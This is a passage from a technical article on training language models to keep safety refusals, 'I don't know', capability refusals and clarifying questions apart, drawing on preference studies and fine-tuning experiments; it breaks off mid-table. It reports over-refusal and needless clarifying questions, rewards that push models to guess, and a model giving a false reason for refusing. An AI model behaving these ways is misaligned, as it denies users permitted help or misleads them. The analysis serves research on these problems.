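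On the website Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two models, then votes for the better response or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-turn comparisons from the site. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which reached 88% accuracy.

The classifier separates ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals. Technical refusals include both knowledge abstention, where the model lacks the information to answer, and capability refusals, where it lacks the ability. In a disclaimer, the model mentions a concern or limitation but still attempts the task.

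| Response | Share of responses (%) | Won / lost / tied (%) | Won against a normal answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2 | 36 / 33 / 31 | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2 | 38 / 34 / 28 | 27 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7 | 30 / 39 / 31 | 25 |
| Technical refusal | 3.2 | 16 / 46 / 39 | 13 |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7 | 8 / 51 / 41 | 4 |

Users disliked both kinds of refusal, but disliked ethical refusals more. Some of the ethical refusals were probably unnecessary, since OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts behind them, and the rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of comparisons on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. Even on prompts flagged as illicit, they won 15% of comparisons, lost 34% and tied the rest.

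A reward model trained on these votes would learn something quite different from the one in the worked example. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of the time and technical refusals about 26%. The table shows the same simple weights as before, fitted to these votes.

| Kind of refusal | How often it won, without ties | Separate weight | Shared weight | Prediction with the shared weight |
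|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 14% | −1.85 | −1.36 | 20% |
| Technical | 26% | −1.06 | −1.36 | 20% |

Both separate weights are negative, so sharing one weight doesn't get the sign wrong for either kind. The errors are about 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 30 and 45 in the worked example. Pooling would make the reward model slightly too lenient towards safety refusals and slightly too harsh towards "I don't know". (The calculation is rough, because in some comparisons both models declined.)

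The invented 20% for factual questions was therefore fairly close to how users vote, but the invented 95% for harmful requests was far too high. A developer who wants a reward model to favour safety refusals that strongly has to get the preference from somewhere other than user votes.

### What model judges prefer

Developers often use language models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Chatbot Arena comparisons as users. The models declared far fewer ties than users did, so comparing wins per loss is fairer than comparing win rates.

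| Response | Users: wins per loss | GPT-4o: wins per loss | Llama 3 70B: wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Technical disclaimer | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Technical refusal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Ethical refusal | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Both model judges penalised technical refusals more than ethical ones, while users did the opposite. This difference remained when Pasch adjusted for the response's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of response it was compared with. With users, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points and a technical refusal by 20. The drops were 12 and 20 points with GPT-4o, and 23 and 29 with Llama.

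Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suspects that safety training has led the model judges to rate such refusals highly, though he did not test the cause. "Bias" may be too strong for some cases. A user who asked for something illicit has a reason to vote against a refusal, and the rating of a judge with no stake in the request may be closer to what the developer wants.

A developer who replaced user votes with judgements from these two models would greatly reduce the penalty for safety refusals but hardly change the penalty for admitting a limitation, even if both were still labelled "refusal". Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may score refusals differently.

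### Wrong answers and no answers

A vote for an answer over "I don't know" is reasonable if the answer is right, but the Chatbot Arena analysis doesn't record whether it was. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled whether answers were correct by preparing the responses in advance. Each of their 599 participants in the United States saw 18 general questions, on subjects such as health and law. Some responses were correct and some were plausible but false. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question."

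On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average satisfaction was about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for false ones and between 1.2 and 1.9 for refusals. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. But those ratings imply an average accuracy of about 3.1 for the false answers, so many participants were probably unsure about them rather than knowingly choosing a falsehood.

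Half of the groups that saw refusals were also given a reason for them, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Even the refusals with the highest satisfaction scored a full point below false answers.

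If a developer used these ratings directly as rewards, a model would do best by never abstaining, since even a certainly wrong answer would score 3.0, more than an abstention would. To make the model abstain whenever its chance of being right fell below 50%, "I don't know" would have to score 3.4, halfway between the ratings for a false answer and a correct one. The incentive to guess is stronger here than under the accuracy scores that Kalai and colleagues criticise, which give zero to both wrong answers and abstentions.

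Raters might penalize abstention less if developers asked them to score a whole session rather than each response. Nahar and colleagues also asked participants to evaluate the whole system at the end, on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, and found no clear difference between systems that refused and the one that never did. Raters would not necessarily reward abstention, though, because participants did not consider a system's answers more accurate when it sometimes declined.

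Ratings also depend on who gives them. People with a stronger wish for definite answers saw less difference in accuracy between true and false responses, and gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. Participants only had to rate the answers, so they had nothing to lose from a false one. Someone deciding on a dose of medicine might value "I don't know" more.

### Hedged answers and clarifying questions

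A model that is unsure can also answer with a warning. Pasch found that technical disclaimers beat normal answers 25% of the time in Chatbot Arena, about twice as often as technical refusals did. Users therefore seem to tolerate stated uncertainty much better when they also get an answer. They still preferred normal answers, but the warning may not be the reason, since models presumably hedge more on difficult questions, where their answers are also more likely to be poor.

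Partial help also makes safety refusals more acceptable to raters. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a study of about 480 participants, who reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance, in which the model gives general information without the details needed to act on it. Participants also rated how ethically appropriate each response was. The style of the response explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. Raters who seem to be judging whether a model should have refused may therefore be judging largely how it responded.

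Clarification requests are harder to assess from votes like these. Pasch's classifier has no category for them, and he analysed only single exchanges, so users voted before they could reply to a question. Suppose one model asks which *Casino Royale* the user means and the other gives the date of the 2006 film. The date immediately helps anyone who meant that film, while the benefit of the question comes only in the next response. Any preference data that compares single responses has this problem, because raters would need to see the rest of the conversation to give a good clarifying question full credit.

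Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studies whether users send another message after a refusal. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used logs of real conversations to compare what users did next in the two cases. He had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

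This study counts refusals for safety, policy and lack of capability as one event. Kireyev also restricted the analysis to prompts with some sign of risk, which probably leaves out most ordinary factual questions. The estimates therefore can't show whether users leave more often after "I won't" or "I don't know". A company that trained a model to keep users talking would apply the same penalty to both. This training might also encourage needless clarifying questions, because a question invites another message and a complete answer may not.

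### Opposite pressures on refusal and honesty

User votes and safety data conflict on safety refusals. The preferences in the safety portion of RewardBench 2 strongly favour apologetic refusals. In Chatbot Arena, however, ethical refusals lost about three times as often as they won on flagged prompts and six times as often overall. None of the evidence here shows comparable support for "I don't know". Arena users, both model judges and the participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment all rated it well below an answer.

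Even with a single "refusal" label, a reward model that uses the prompt well would reward refusing requests that look harmful and penalize declining to answer factual questions. A language model trained on that reward would become stricter about safety but more likely to guess. The argument for mixing the two kinds of refusal predicts instead that the model would become more cautious in general.

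If the reward model made poor use of the prompt, some of the reward for safety refusals would spread to "I don't know" and offset the raters' dislike of it. Using one signal for both kinds of refusal could then accidentally make a model more honest about what it doesn't know, though it would also encourage stock refusals to questions it could have answered. Separating the signals would remove that benefit, and if the separate rewards were based on user satisfaction, they would discourage "I don't know" more consistently than a shared one.

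It is uncertain how strongly these pressures act on leading models, because their developers keep most of their preference data private. A developer can tell raters to check the facts and prefer "I don't know" to a false answer, and the resulting labels could differ greatly from Chatbot Arena votes. The instruction works only if raters can recognize false answers, and participants in the experiment did so imperfectly. For knowledge abstention, a typed signal therefore needs a label that depends on whether the model's own answer would have been correct, regardless of what raters think of the refusal.

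## Keeping the behaviours apart through the training data and the model's internals

A label that depends on the reason for declining is useful even before a developer trains a reward model. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the responses in its training data, so the most direct way to separate the kinds of non-compliance is to pair each request with a response that fits the reason for declining it.

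### Relabelling refusals by reason

Most developers would first have to find the refusals in their dataset, where all kinds are mixed together. Von Recum and colleagues repeatedly searched for examples close in meaning to the refusals they had already found, and used a language model to check the candidates. Such a search could easily miss clarification requests, because "Which film do you mean?" has little in common with an apology. Searching for each kind separately, starting from a few examples, might find more of them.

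The developer then labels each refusal with its reason. The request is a better guide than the old response, which may give a false reason or none. But judging from the request alone requires deciding whether the model should decline it. Von Recum and colleagues did not address that question because the answer varies with culture, law and personal views. For knowledge abstention, the developer also has to test what the model knows.

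The last step is to rewrite the response. Suppose someone asks an assistant when a friend's flight lands. Variations on this request can call for any of the four kinds of non-compliance, and for each there is a very similar request that the model should answer.

| Request | Reason for declining | Rewritten response | Similar request to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does Anna's flight land? | Clarification: no flight or date given | Which flight is she on, and on what day? | The same question with her itinerary pasted in |
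| Has flight 482 landed yet? | Capability: no live flight data | I can't see live flight data, but the airport's arrivals page will show it. | The same question with a flight tracker connected |
| What time did Anna's grandmother land in Lisbon on 3 March 1974? | Knowledge: no reliable record | I don't know. The airline may have kept records. | On what date did Charles Lindbergh land in Paris? |
| A court has ordered me to stay away from Anna. When does she land, so I can be waiting? | Safety: likely harm to Anna | I won't help you meet someone a court has told you to avoid. | A court has ordered my ex to stay away from me. How do I keep my flight details private? |

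The assistant may have two reasons to decline the request about the court order, since it might also lack flight data. Von Recum and colleagues allow several labels per refusal and keep a label if a large enough share of annotators chose it. If all four annotators chose safety, two chose capability and one chose missing context, a threshold of one half would keep the safety and capability labels.

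The rewritten response still needs an order of priority for the reasons it gives. If the model has an objection and also lacks the flight data tool, it should state the objection and not blame the missing tool, because flight data would not remove the objection. If it lacks both the tool and the flight number, it should mention the tool, because asking for a number it can't look up wastes the user's time. A missing detail should come first only when it determines whether there is an objection, such as the user's relationship to Anna.

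Some kinds of refusal will be rare in the existing data. Von Recum and colleagues generated 8,000 artificial examples per category, then varied the requests with slang and spelling mistakes and made the responses shorter, longer or gentler. Varied responses should weaken the link to any one stock phrase, although Kim and Kim found that leaving the phrase out worked better for safety refusals. The examples were made to train classifiers, so they don't show whether a chatbot trained on them would keep the kinds apart. They also leave out refusals based on a developer's own instructions, which public datasets rarely contain.

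### Finding the examples that matter

Rewriting every refusal in a large dataset is expensive. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests whether a developer can get most of the effect by changing the few examples that influence abstention most. It ranks training examples with influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

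f measures how much probability the model assigns to suitable abstentions on 300 separate questions, and L(z) is the training loss on example z. ∇ is how a quantity changes with each of the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A positive score predicts that the example strengthens abstention, and a negative score predicts that the example weakens it.

The researchers ranked 64,000 examples by their predicted effect on abstention and selected the 1,600 at each end, or 2.5% of the data per end. One example predicted to strengthen abstention was a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. One predicted to weaken it was a confident comparison of two obscure pieces of music. The researchers then retrained four models after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses.

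Deleting examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted. A developer therefore can't count on removing the behaviour by deleting examples that look bad. Rewriting the examples worked in both directions, raising abstention when the new responses were abstentions and lowering it when they were promises to comply. These changes were generally larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples.

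The table shows what happens when examples that were predicted to weaken abstention are turned into abstentions. The rates for answerable questions are estimates calculated from the published recall, precision and accuracy. They make it possible to calculate d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes questions it should decline from those it should answer.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Answerable questions declined (%) | d′ |
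|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 → 49 | 14 → 25 | 0.7 → 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 → 63 | 13 → 27 | 1.1 → 0.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 → 49 | 13 → 16 | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 → 63 | 11 → 24 | 1.1 → 1.0 |

In three of the models, mistaken abstentions roughly doubled and d′ fell slightly. The researchers call the increase in over-refusal minor, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. The models became readier to abstain but no better at recognising when they should, and one likely cause is that the new responses came from a pool of 80 general-purpose abstentions, whether or not the question had an answer.

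The change was more selective across kinds of question. Abstention rose most on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, which together made up most of the 300 questions used for the ranking. On questions with missing details, rewriting the selected examples often had less effect than rewriting random ones. The same training can therefore affect knowledge abstention and clarification differently, even though both come from uncertainty.

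The researchers did not test whether the rewritten abstentions changed safety refusals. They applied the method separately to safety in OLMo2-7B, using the examples predicted to strengthen refusal. The model's score on harmful jailbreak prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but its XSTest score fell from 0.52 to 0.25. They attribute the drop to over-refusal, but the XSTest score also fell to 0.25 when they rewrote the same examples to encourage compliance, so it can't be measuring over-refusal alone.

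Their safety questions also contain a labelling error of the kind that typed training is meant to prevent. In the target response to a request for code to exploit a known flaw in Windows, the model claims to lack "the specific data or framework" needed. A ranking based on such targets would pick out examples that teach inability as well as objection. The mistake is easy to make, since these researchers made it despite deliberately keeping the two behaviours in separate tests.

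Influence scores for a large model take a lot of compute, but the ranking from the 1-billion-parameter model generally beat random selection in the other three models. A developer could therefore use a small model to find the examples, then have people check the reason and the new response for each one.

### Contrast examples for every kind

Rewriting refusals teaches a model how to decline, while the right-hand column of the flight table teaches it when not to. The simplified formula for s(x) shows why both are needed. Suppose the model represents a request to decline as c + t, where c is everything the request shares with its answerable relative, such as airports and friends, and t is the reason for declining. Training on the refusal adds η(c + t) to the weights. If the relative is represented by c alone, training on its answer subtracts ηc:

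η(c + t) − ηc = ηt

Only the reason for declining is left. But with ten refusals and one contrast example, the total is η(9c + 10t), so most of the push towards declining anything about flights remains.

Jain and colleagues' experiments roughly match this account. One contrast example per refusal stopped the spread to quiz questions, and one for every ten refusals removed about 45% of the added over-refusal. The formula predicts only 10%. The reduction was probably larger because training makes larger corrections on examples the model still gets wrong.

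Contrast examples for one kind of declining can't be relied on to prevent too much of another, because each kind's examples resemble the requests to decline in different ways. Training on a harmless question about a court order doesn't teach the model to answer questions about Lindbergh. Son and colleagues found that safety data with many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones reduced over-refusal in two of three models but made all three decline more quiz questions.

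Each kind also needs its own way of making contrast examples. For clarification, the developer adds the missing detail. For safety, the developer removes the harm but keeps the alarming words. For capability, the developer has to connect the missing tool, which a dataset of plain text can't do. Knowledge abstention is the hardest, because the contrast example must be a question that this particular model can answer, and what it can answer may change during training, as Zhu and colleagues found. The order of training matters too, so spreading the contrast examples throughout is safer than finishing with one kind.

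### A separate token for each kind of refusal

Even with well-matched data, a developer may want to change how readily a model declines without retraining it. Jain and colleagues made this possible by starting every training response with a special token, a marker that the model treats as a single word. One token stands for an ordinary response, and each of the others stands for a kind of refusal. The model learns to produce the token first and then a response that matches it.

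They used the five categories in CoCoNot. These cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need something the model does not support, treat the model as a person, or raise safety concerns. Before the model writes anything, it assigns a probability pₖ to the token for each category k. The developer sets a threshold Tₖ for each category, and the model declines for reason k if

pₖ > Tₖ

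If several categories pass their thresholds, the most probable one can take priority. If none does, the software inserts the token for an ordinary response. Lowering a category's threshold makes that kind of refusal more common, and setting it to 1 switches that category's token off.

Suppose the model gives the safety token a probability of 0.3 for a disguised request for malware, and gives the incomplete token the same probability for a slightly vague question about train times. In both cases, the other refusal tokens have probabilities close to 0. With a single token for all refusals, both requests would score about 0.3, and any threshold low enough for the model to refuse the malware request would also make it refuse the train question. With separate tokens, the developer can set the safety threshold at 0.2 and the threshold for incomplete requests at 0.5. The model then refuses to write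 the malware and answers the train question.

When Jain and colleagues suppressed one category's token, refusals in that category fell while refusals in the others stayed largely unchanged. This is encouraging because changing a threshold doesn't alter the model's weights, so it can't cause a cross-effect through training. The original fine-tuning still can, so the method needs contrast examples.

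The refusals about dates had much less effect when Jain and colleagues added them only during preference training. A developer who wants typed refusals should therefore introduce them in supervised fine-tuning, then refine them with preference training.

Changing the thresholds can't fix poorly chosen categories. None of the five categories is reserved for knowledge abstention, so the question about Anna's grandmother, which has an answer the model doesn't know, doesn't fit naturally into any of them. Adding a sixth token would mean relabelling old examples, writing new refusals and contrast examples, retraining the model and choosing another threshold. Von Recum and colleagues designed their taxonomy so that developers can add or replace categories, for example to fit another country's laws, but every added category creates more borderline cases.

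The model also picks up labelling errors from its training data. If the data label some objections as unsupported requests, the model may assign a high probability to the unsupported-request token for a disguised malware request. A stricter safety threshold would then miss the request, and a looser threshold for unsupported requests could let it through.

### Different words, same decision

A token may also control the reason a model gives for refusing, but not whether it refuses. Suppose a model gives a request for malware a probability of 0.6 for the safety token, 0.3 for the unsupported token and 0.1 for an ordinary response. If the developer switches off the safety token and the threshold for the unsupported token is 0.2, the model will still decline, but will claim that it lacks the ability. The count of safety refusals falls even though the model still refuses, and the user gets a false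 reason. To detect this, a developer has to read what the model writes after the change instead of counting tokens.

Experiments on models without such tokens show that the wording of a refusal can change while the model still usually declines. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* tested Gemma-2-9B on requests for things like its system prompt, which it normally declined by describing itself as an AI assistant. The researchers added the direction for harmful requests to the model's activations. At the highest strength, words about harm and safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. The model still declined more than 80% of the time. When asked for the text of its safety guidelines, it now replied that it would not assist in illegal or harmful activities.

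The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests raised phrases such as "as a language model" from 0.2 to 2.8 per hundred tokens. Each test used ten prompts, and the researchers counted words from a fixed list. Still, a developer who checked only the wording of these refusals would think their reason had changed, even though the questions were the same.

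*From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (2026) offers some evidence that category tokens affect more than wording. It finds separable directions for the categories in the activations of a version of Llama 3 8B trained with the tokens. The researchers turn these directions into steering vectors, use a small classifier to decide when to apply them, and report better safety and reliability. But Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for the same categories in models without the tokens, and adding any of them at full strength still made Gemma refuse nearly everything. Finding separable directions is therefore not enough to show that the decisions behind the refusals are separate.

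A stronger test would repeat the experiment with pooled and typed signals, giving one copy of the model category tokens and the other a single refusal token. If extra safety refusals raised over-abstention equally in both copies, the category tokens would have organised the explanations without preventing the cross-effect.

### Protecting refusals during other training

A developer can also stop new training from changing the internal features that an existing behaviour depends on. Mahmoud and colleagues developed a method for this after finding that making a model more truthful weakened its safety refusals.

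Mahmoud and colleagues first looked for the parts of the model that both behaviours use. A model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The researchers switched off each head in turn and measured whether this lowered the probability of a wrong answer more than that of a right one. They then made the same comparison between refusals and harmful replies. Some heads mattered for both behaviours, and disabling the 20 that overlapped most made the model give many more unsafe replies.

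Protecting whole heads would also block useful learning, since one head can carry several kinds of information. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder to split the heads' activity into features. They used about 200 harmful requests to find features linked to refusals, and 500 common-sense questions to find features linked to wrong answers. They protected only the refusal features that were not also linked to wrong answers.

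During fine-tuning, each step proposes a change g to the model. The method removes the part of g that lies along the protected features:

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Here Π(g) is the projection of g onto the protected features. If g were (3, 4) and the first number belonged to a protected feature, the model would receive only (0, 4).

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training it on common-sense questions, with and without harmful examples mixed in. They compared the results with those of the same light form of fine-tuning without protection.

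| Training data | Refusal features protected | Average accuracy on seven tasks (%) | Unsafe replies, AdvBench (%) | Unsafe replies, StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 67.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Harmless | No | 76.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Harmless | Yes | 75.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 10% harmful examples added | No | 75.4 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| 10% harmful examples added | Yes | 73.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

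With harmless data there was little to protect against, and the difference on AdvBench was about a dozen replies. When the training data included harmful examples, protection prevented most of the damage and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left unsafe replies at 40% on AdvBench and 23% on StrongReject, so choosing the right features accounted for most of the benefit on AdvBench but less than half of it on StrongReject. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

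(Mahmoud and colleagues also claim a gain of about 19 points in accuracy over full fine-tuning. They give its average as 56.15%, but the seven scores they list average 68.7%, which makes the gain about 6 points.)

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) raises the more basic objection that helpful and harmful fine-tuning change a model's weights in largely the same directions. It finds no separate directions for safety, and concludes that filtering out the safety-relevant ones suppresses learning in general. Mahmoud and colleagues lost only 1 to 2 points of accuracy, which suggests that features chosen from activations can be a narrower target. But common-sense questions have little to do with declining, so this was a fairly easy case.

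Protecting safety refusals while teaching a model to say "I don't know" could be harder. If the proposed change has a cosine of 0.05 with a single protected direction, as in Aaliyan's measurements of the two kinds of refusal, it keeps 99.9% of its length. At 0.79, the highest value that Son and colleagues found, it keeps only 61%, so protection would block much of what the model needs to learn to abstain. These cosines compare activations, however, and the overlap between training updates may differ.

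Mahmoud and colleagues did not test abstention, so their results don't show whether protecting safety refusals makes a model say "I don't know" less often. They also did not try protecting knowledge abstention during safety training, where Son and colleagues found the more consistent cross-effect. The features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues identified would be a natural starting point for that. A developer would still need a sparse autoencoder for its model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained theirs on a billion tokens of text, and they regard the need for one as a practical obstacle at larger scales.

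## Keeping the behaviours apart through separate rewards

Protecting internal features takes tools that many developers lack, but anyone who uses reinforcement learning has to choose a reward. With a typed reward, developers can score each kind of non-compliance by its own standard. "I don't know" is a good response when the model's answer would probably have been wrong, and a clarifying question is good when the user's reply leads to a better answer. A capability refusal is right when the model lacks the tool it needs, which a program can often check against the list of connected tools. A safety refusal should prevent harm while giving whatever help is safe.

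### Scoring what a model knows

The simplest reward for knowledge abstention scores "I don't know" between a right answer and a wrong one. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training method compares several responses to the same question. If the other responses are all wrong, "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely, but if enough of them are right, it scores below average and becomes less likely. A fixed score for abstaining can therefore teach a model to abstain on some questions and answer others.

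Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. When abstaining had its own score, training reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. When abstentions earned the same −1 as wrong answers, the trained model got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. The separate score therefore led to about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

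Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. The table includes the share of right answers, calculated from their published results.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 made the model decline about 9 more questions per hundred, and nearly all of these replaced wrong answers. Raising it to 0.5 added another 10, of which about 6 replaced right answers. The answering threshold predicts this, because at a reward of 0.5 an ideal learner also declines questions it would get right 50 to 75% of the time.

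Learning from rewards also caused less over-abstention than imitation did. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model to copy "I don't know" on every question that it had failed in all of 256 attempts. On school maths problems, which were not part of the training, this model declined 91% of the time, while the model trained with the three-way reward declined 3%. They also tried using the 256 attempts to set the reward, giving a full point for abstaining on the failed questions, but the overall score on CRAG fell slightly. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model learned.

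*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses this problem in models that search for information. It sets a different reward for abstaining on each question, based on 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right. Abstaining might earn 0.2 on a question the model usually gets right and 0.9 on one it usually gets wrong. During training, the method lowers these rewards if the model abstains too often and raises them if it abstains too rarely.

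A developer can also stop rewarding "I don't know" altogether. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer every question and state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the model does best by stating 60%.

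| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model gets the highest expected reward by being honest, and that reward is p² when its answer has a chance p of being right. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

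Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with some of the supporting paragraphs missing. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37 with a reward for accuracy alone and 0.03 with the combined reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other test sets, the gap with the combined reward rose to 0.21, so stated confidence is much less reliable on unfamiliar questions. It was still smaller than the gap with the accuracy reward (0.46) or for the untrained model (0.40).

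*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which deals with agents, points out that a right answer earns no more than a wrong one when both are given with zero confidence. Its own reward always scores right answers higher than wrong ones.

After such training, developers can set the threshold for abstaining outside the model, so a quiz app and a medical app could use the same model with different thresholds. The training also never rewards declining, so no such reward could lead the model to decline other requests, although Damani and colleagues did not test safety refusals.

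### What a clarifying question is worth

A clarifying question delays the answer, so its value depends on what the user's reply adds. Suppose 70% of the people who ask when *Casino Royale* came out mean the 2006 film. A right date is worth 1 point, a wrong date 0, and having to reply to a question costs the user 0.1. Giving the 2006 date immediately is worth 0.7 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9. If 95% of users meant the 2006 film, the immediate answer would be worth 0.95 and the question would no longer be worth its cost. (Giving both dates may beat either option, since it costs the user only a few seconds of reading.)

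Whether an agent should ask also depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct flight booking earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 5. If the agent is 95% sure which flight to book, booking it has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70, so it should ask. Without retraining the models, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have them weigh the expected gain from a question against the burden it puts on the user. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

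Training can build the same comparison into the reward. Raters who compare single responses never see what a question leads to, so *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) assigns preferences after a simulated reply. One model plays several users who mean different things by the same request, and the assistant answers each one. The preferred response is the one that gives the most users the answer they wanted. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Compared with standard labels, this method improved how well the model's answers matched what users wanted by 5%, and how accurately it decided when to ask by 3%. *CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea to longer conversations by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go and scoring the response on that.

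*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that rewards the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. The first reward adds 0.3 points when the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask. It also subtracts 0.3 when the model asks about a clear request, and gives no bonus for answering one without asking. The second reward measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the reply, and the reward is 0.3 times the logarithm of the ratio of the first estimate to the second, within limits. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the question earns 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. An empty question earns nothing from this second reward.

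On questions about financial tables, a Qwen2.5-7B model with only supervised fine-tuning never asked for clarification. After training with CIGAsk, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answer-quality score rose from 0.58 to 0.80. But only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so the model would make roughly 22 needless requests for every 14 useful ones.

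The bonus encourages this. If the model assigns probability b to a request being ambiguous, the average reward is 0.3b − 0.3(1 − b) for asking and −0.3b for not asking. Asking is better whenever b is above one third, even though many of those requests are probably clear. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty for asking about clear requests.

### Judging the harm in a response

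*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods that separate safety from other goals. Safe RLHF trains a separate model to score harm and limits the average score. Training maximises helpfulness minus λ times the harm score, and λ rises while the average is over the limit. OpenAI's rule-based rewards split a safety policy into separate clauses to give the model more detailed feedback. With either method, a developer can in principle make a model safer without changing the reward for "I don't know".

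Many models still learned to decide from the request alone whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI give an example in which the company's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with more suspicious wording.

Their alternative, safe completion, scores the response. One reward model gives it a safety score s and another a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the total reward is

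r = h × s

A dangerous response earns no reward, however helpful it is. A safe response can earn a high reward by helping directly, with an answer, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is safe but not very helpful, so it earns little reward even when the request is dangerous.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found its responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. On openly malicious requests about illicit activities, however, an automatic grader rated it slightly less safe.

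This experiment resembles the missing comparison of pooled and typed signals, since it changes how training treats refusals and keeps most other things constant. But all the test prompts concerned safety, so it does not show whether training changed how the model declines out of uncertainty.

OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), researchers increasingly train models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* aims to leave the decision to refuse unchanged and improve only what the model says when it refuses.

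### Four requests under two rewards

The table below compares pooled and typed rewards for one request of each kind. The pooled reward, given first in each cell, is 1 for any non-compliance and 0 for an attempt to comply. The typed rewards for the film come from the calculation above, and those for the lock are illustrative values of h × s. For the novel and the drawing, the typed reward is 0.3 for declining, or 1 if the reason is right.

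| Request | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" | Response that fits the reason | Attempt to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
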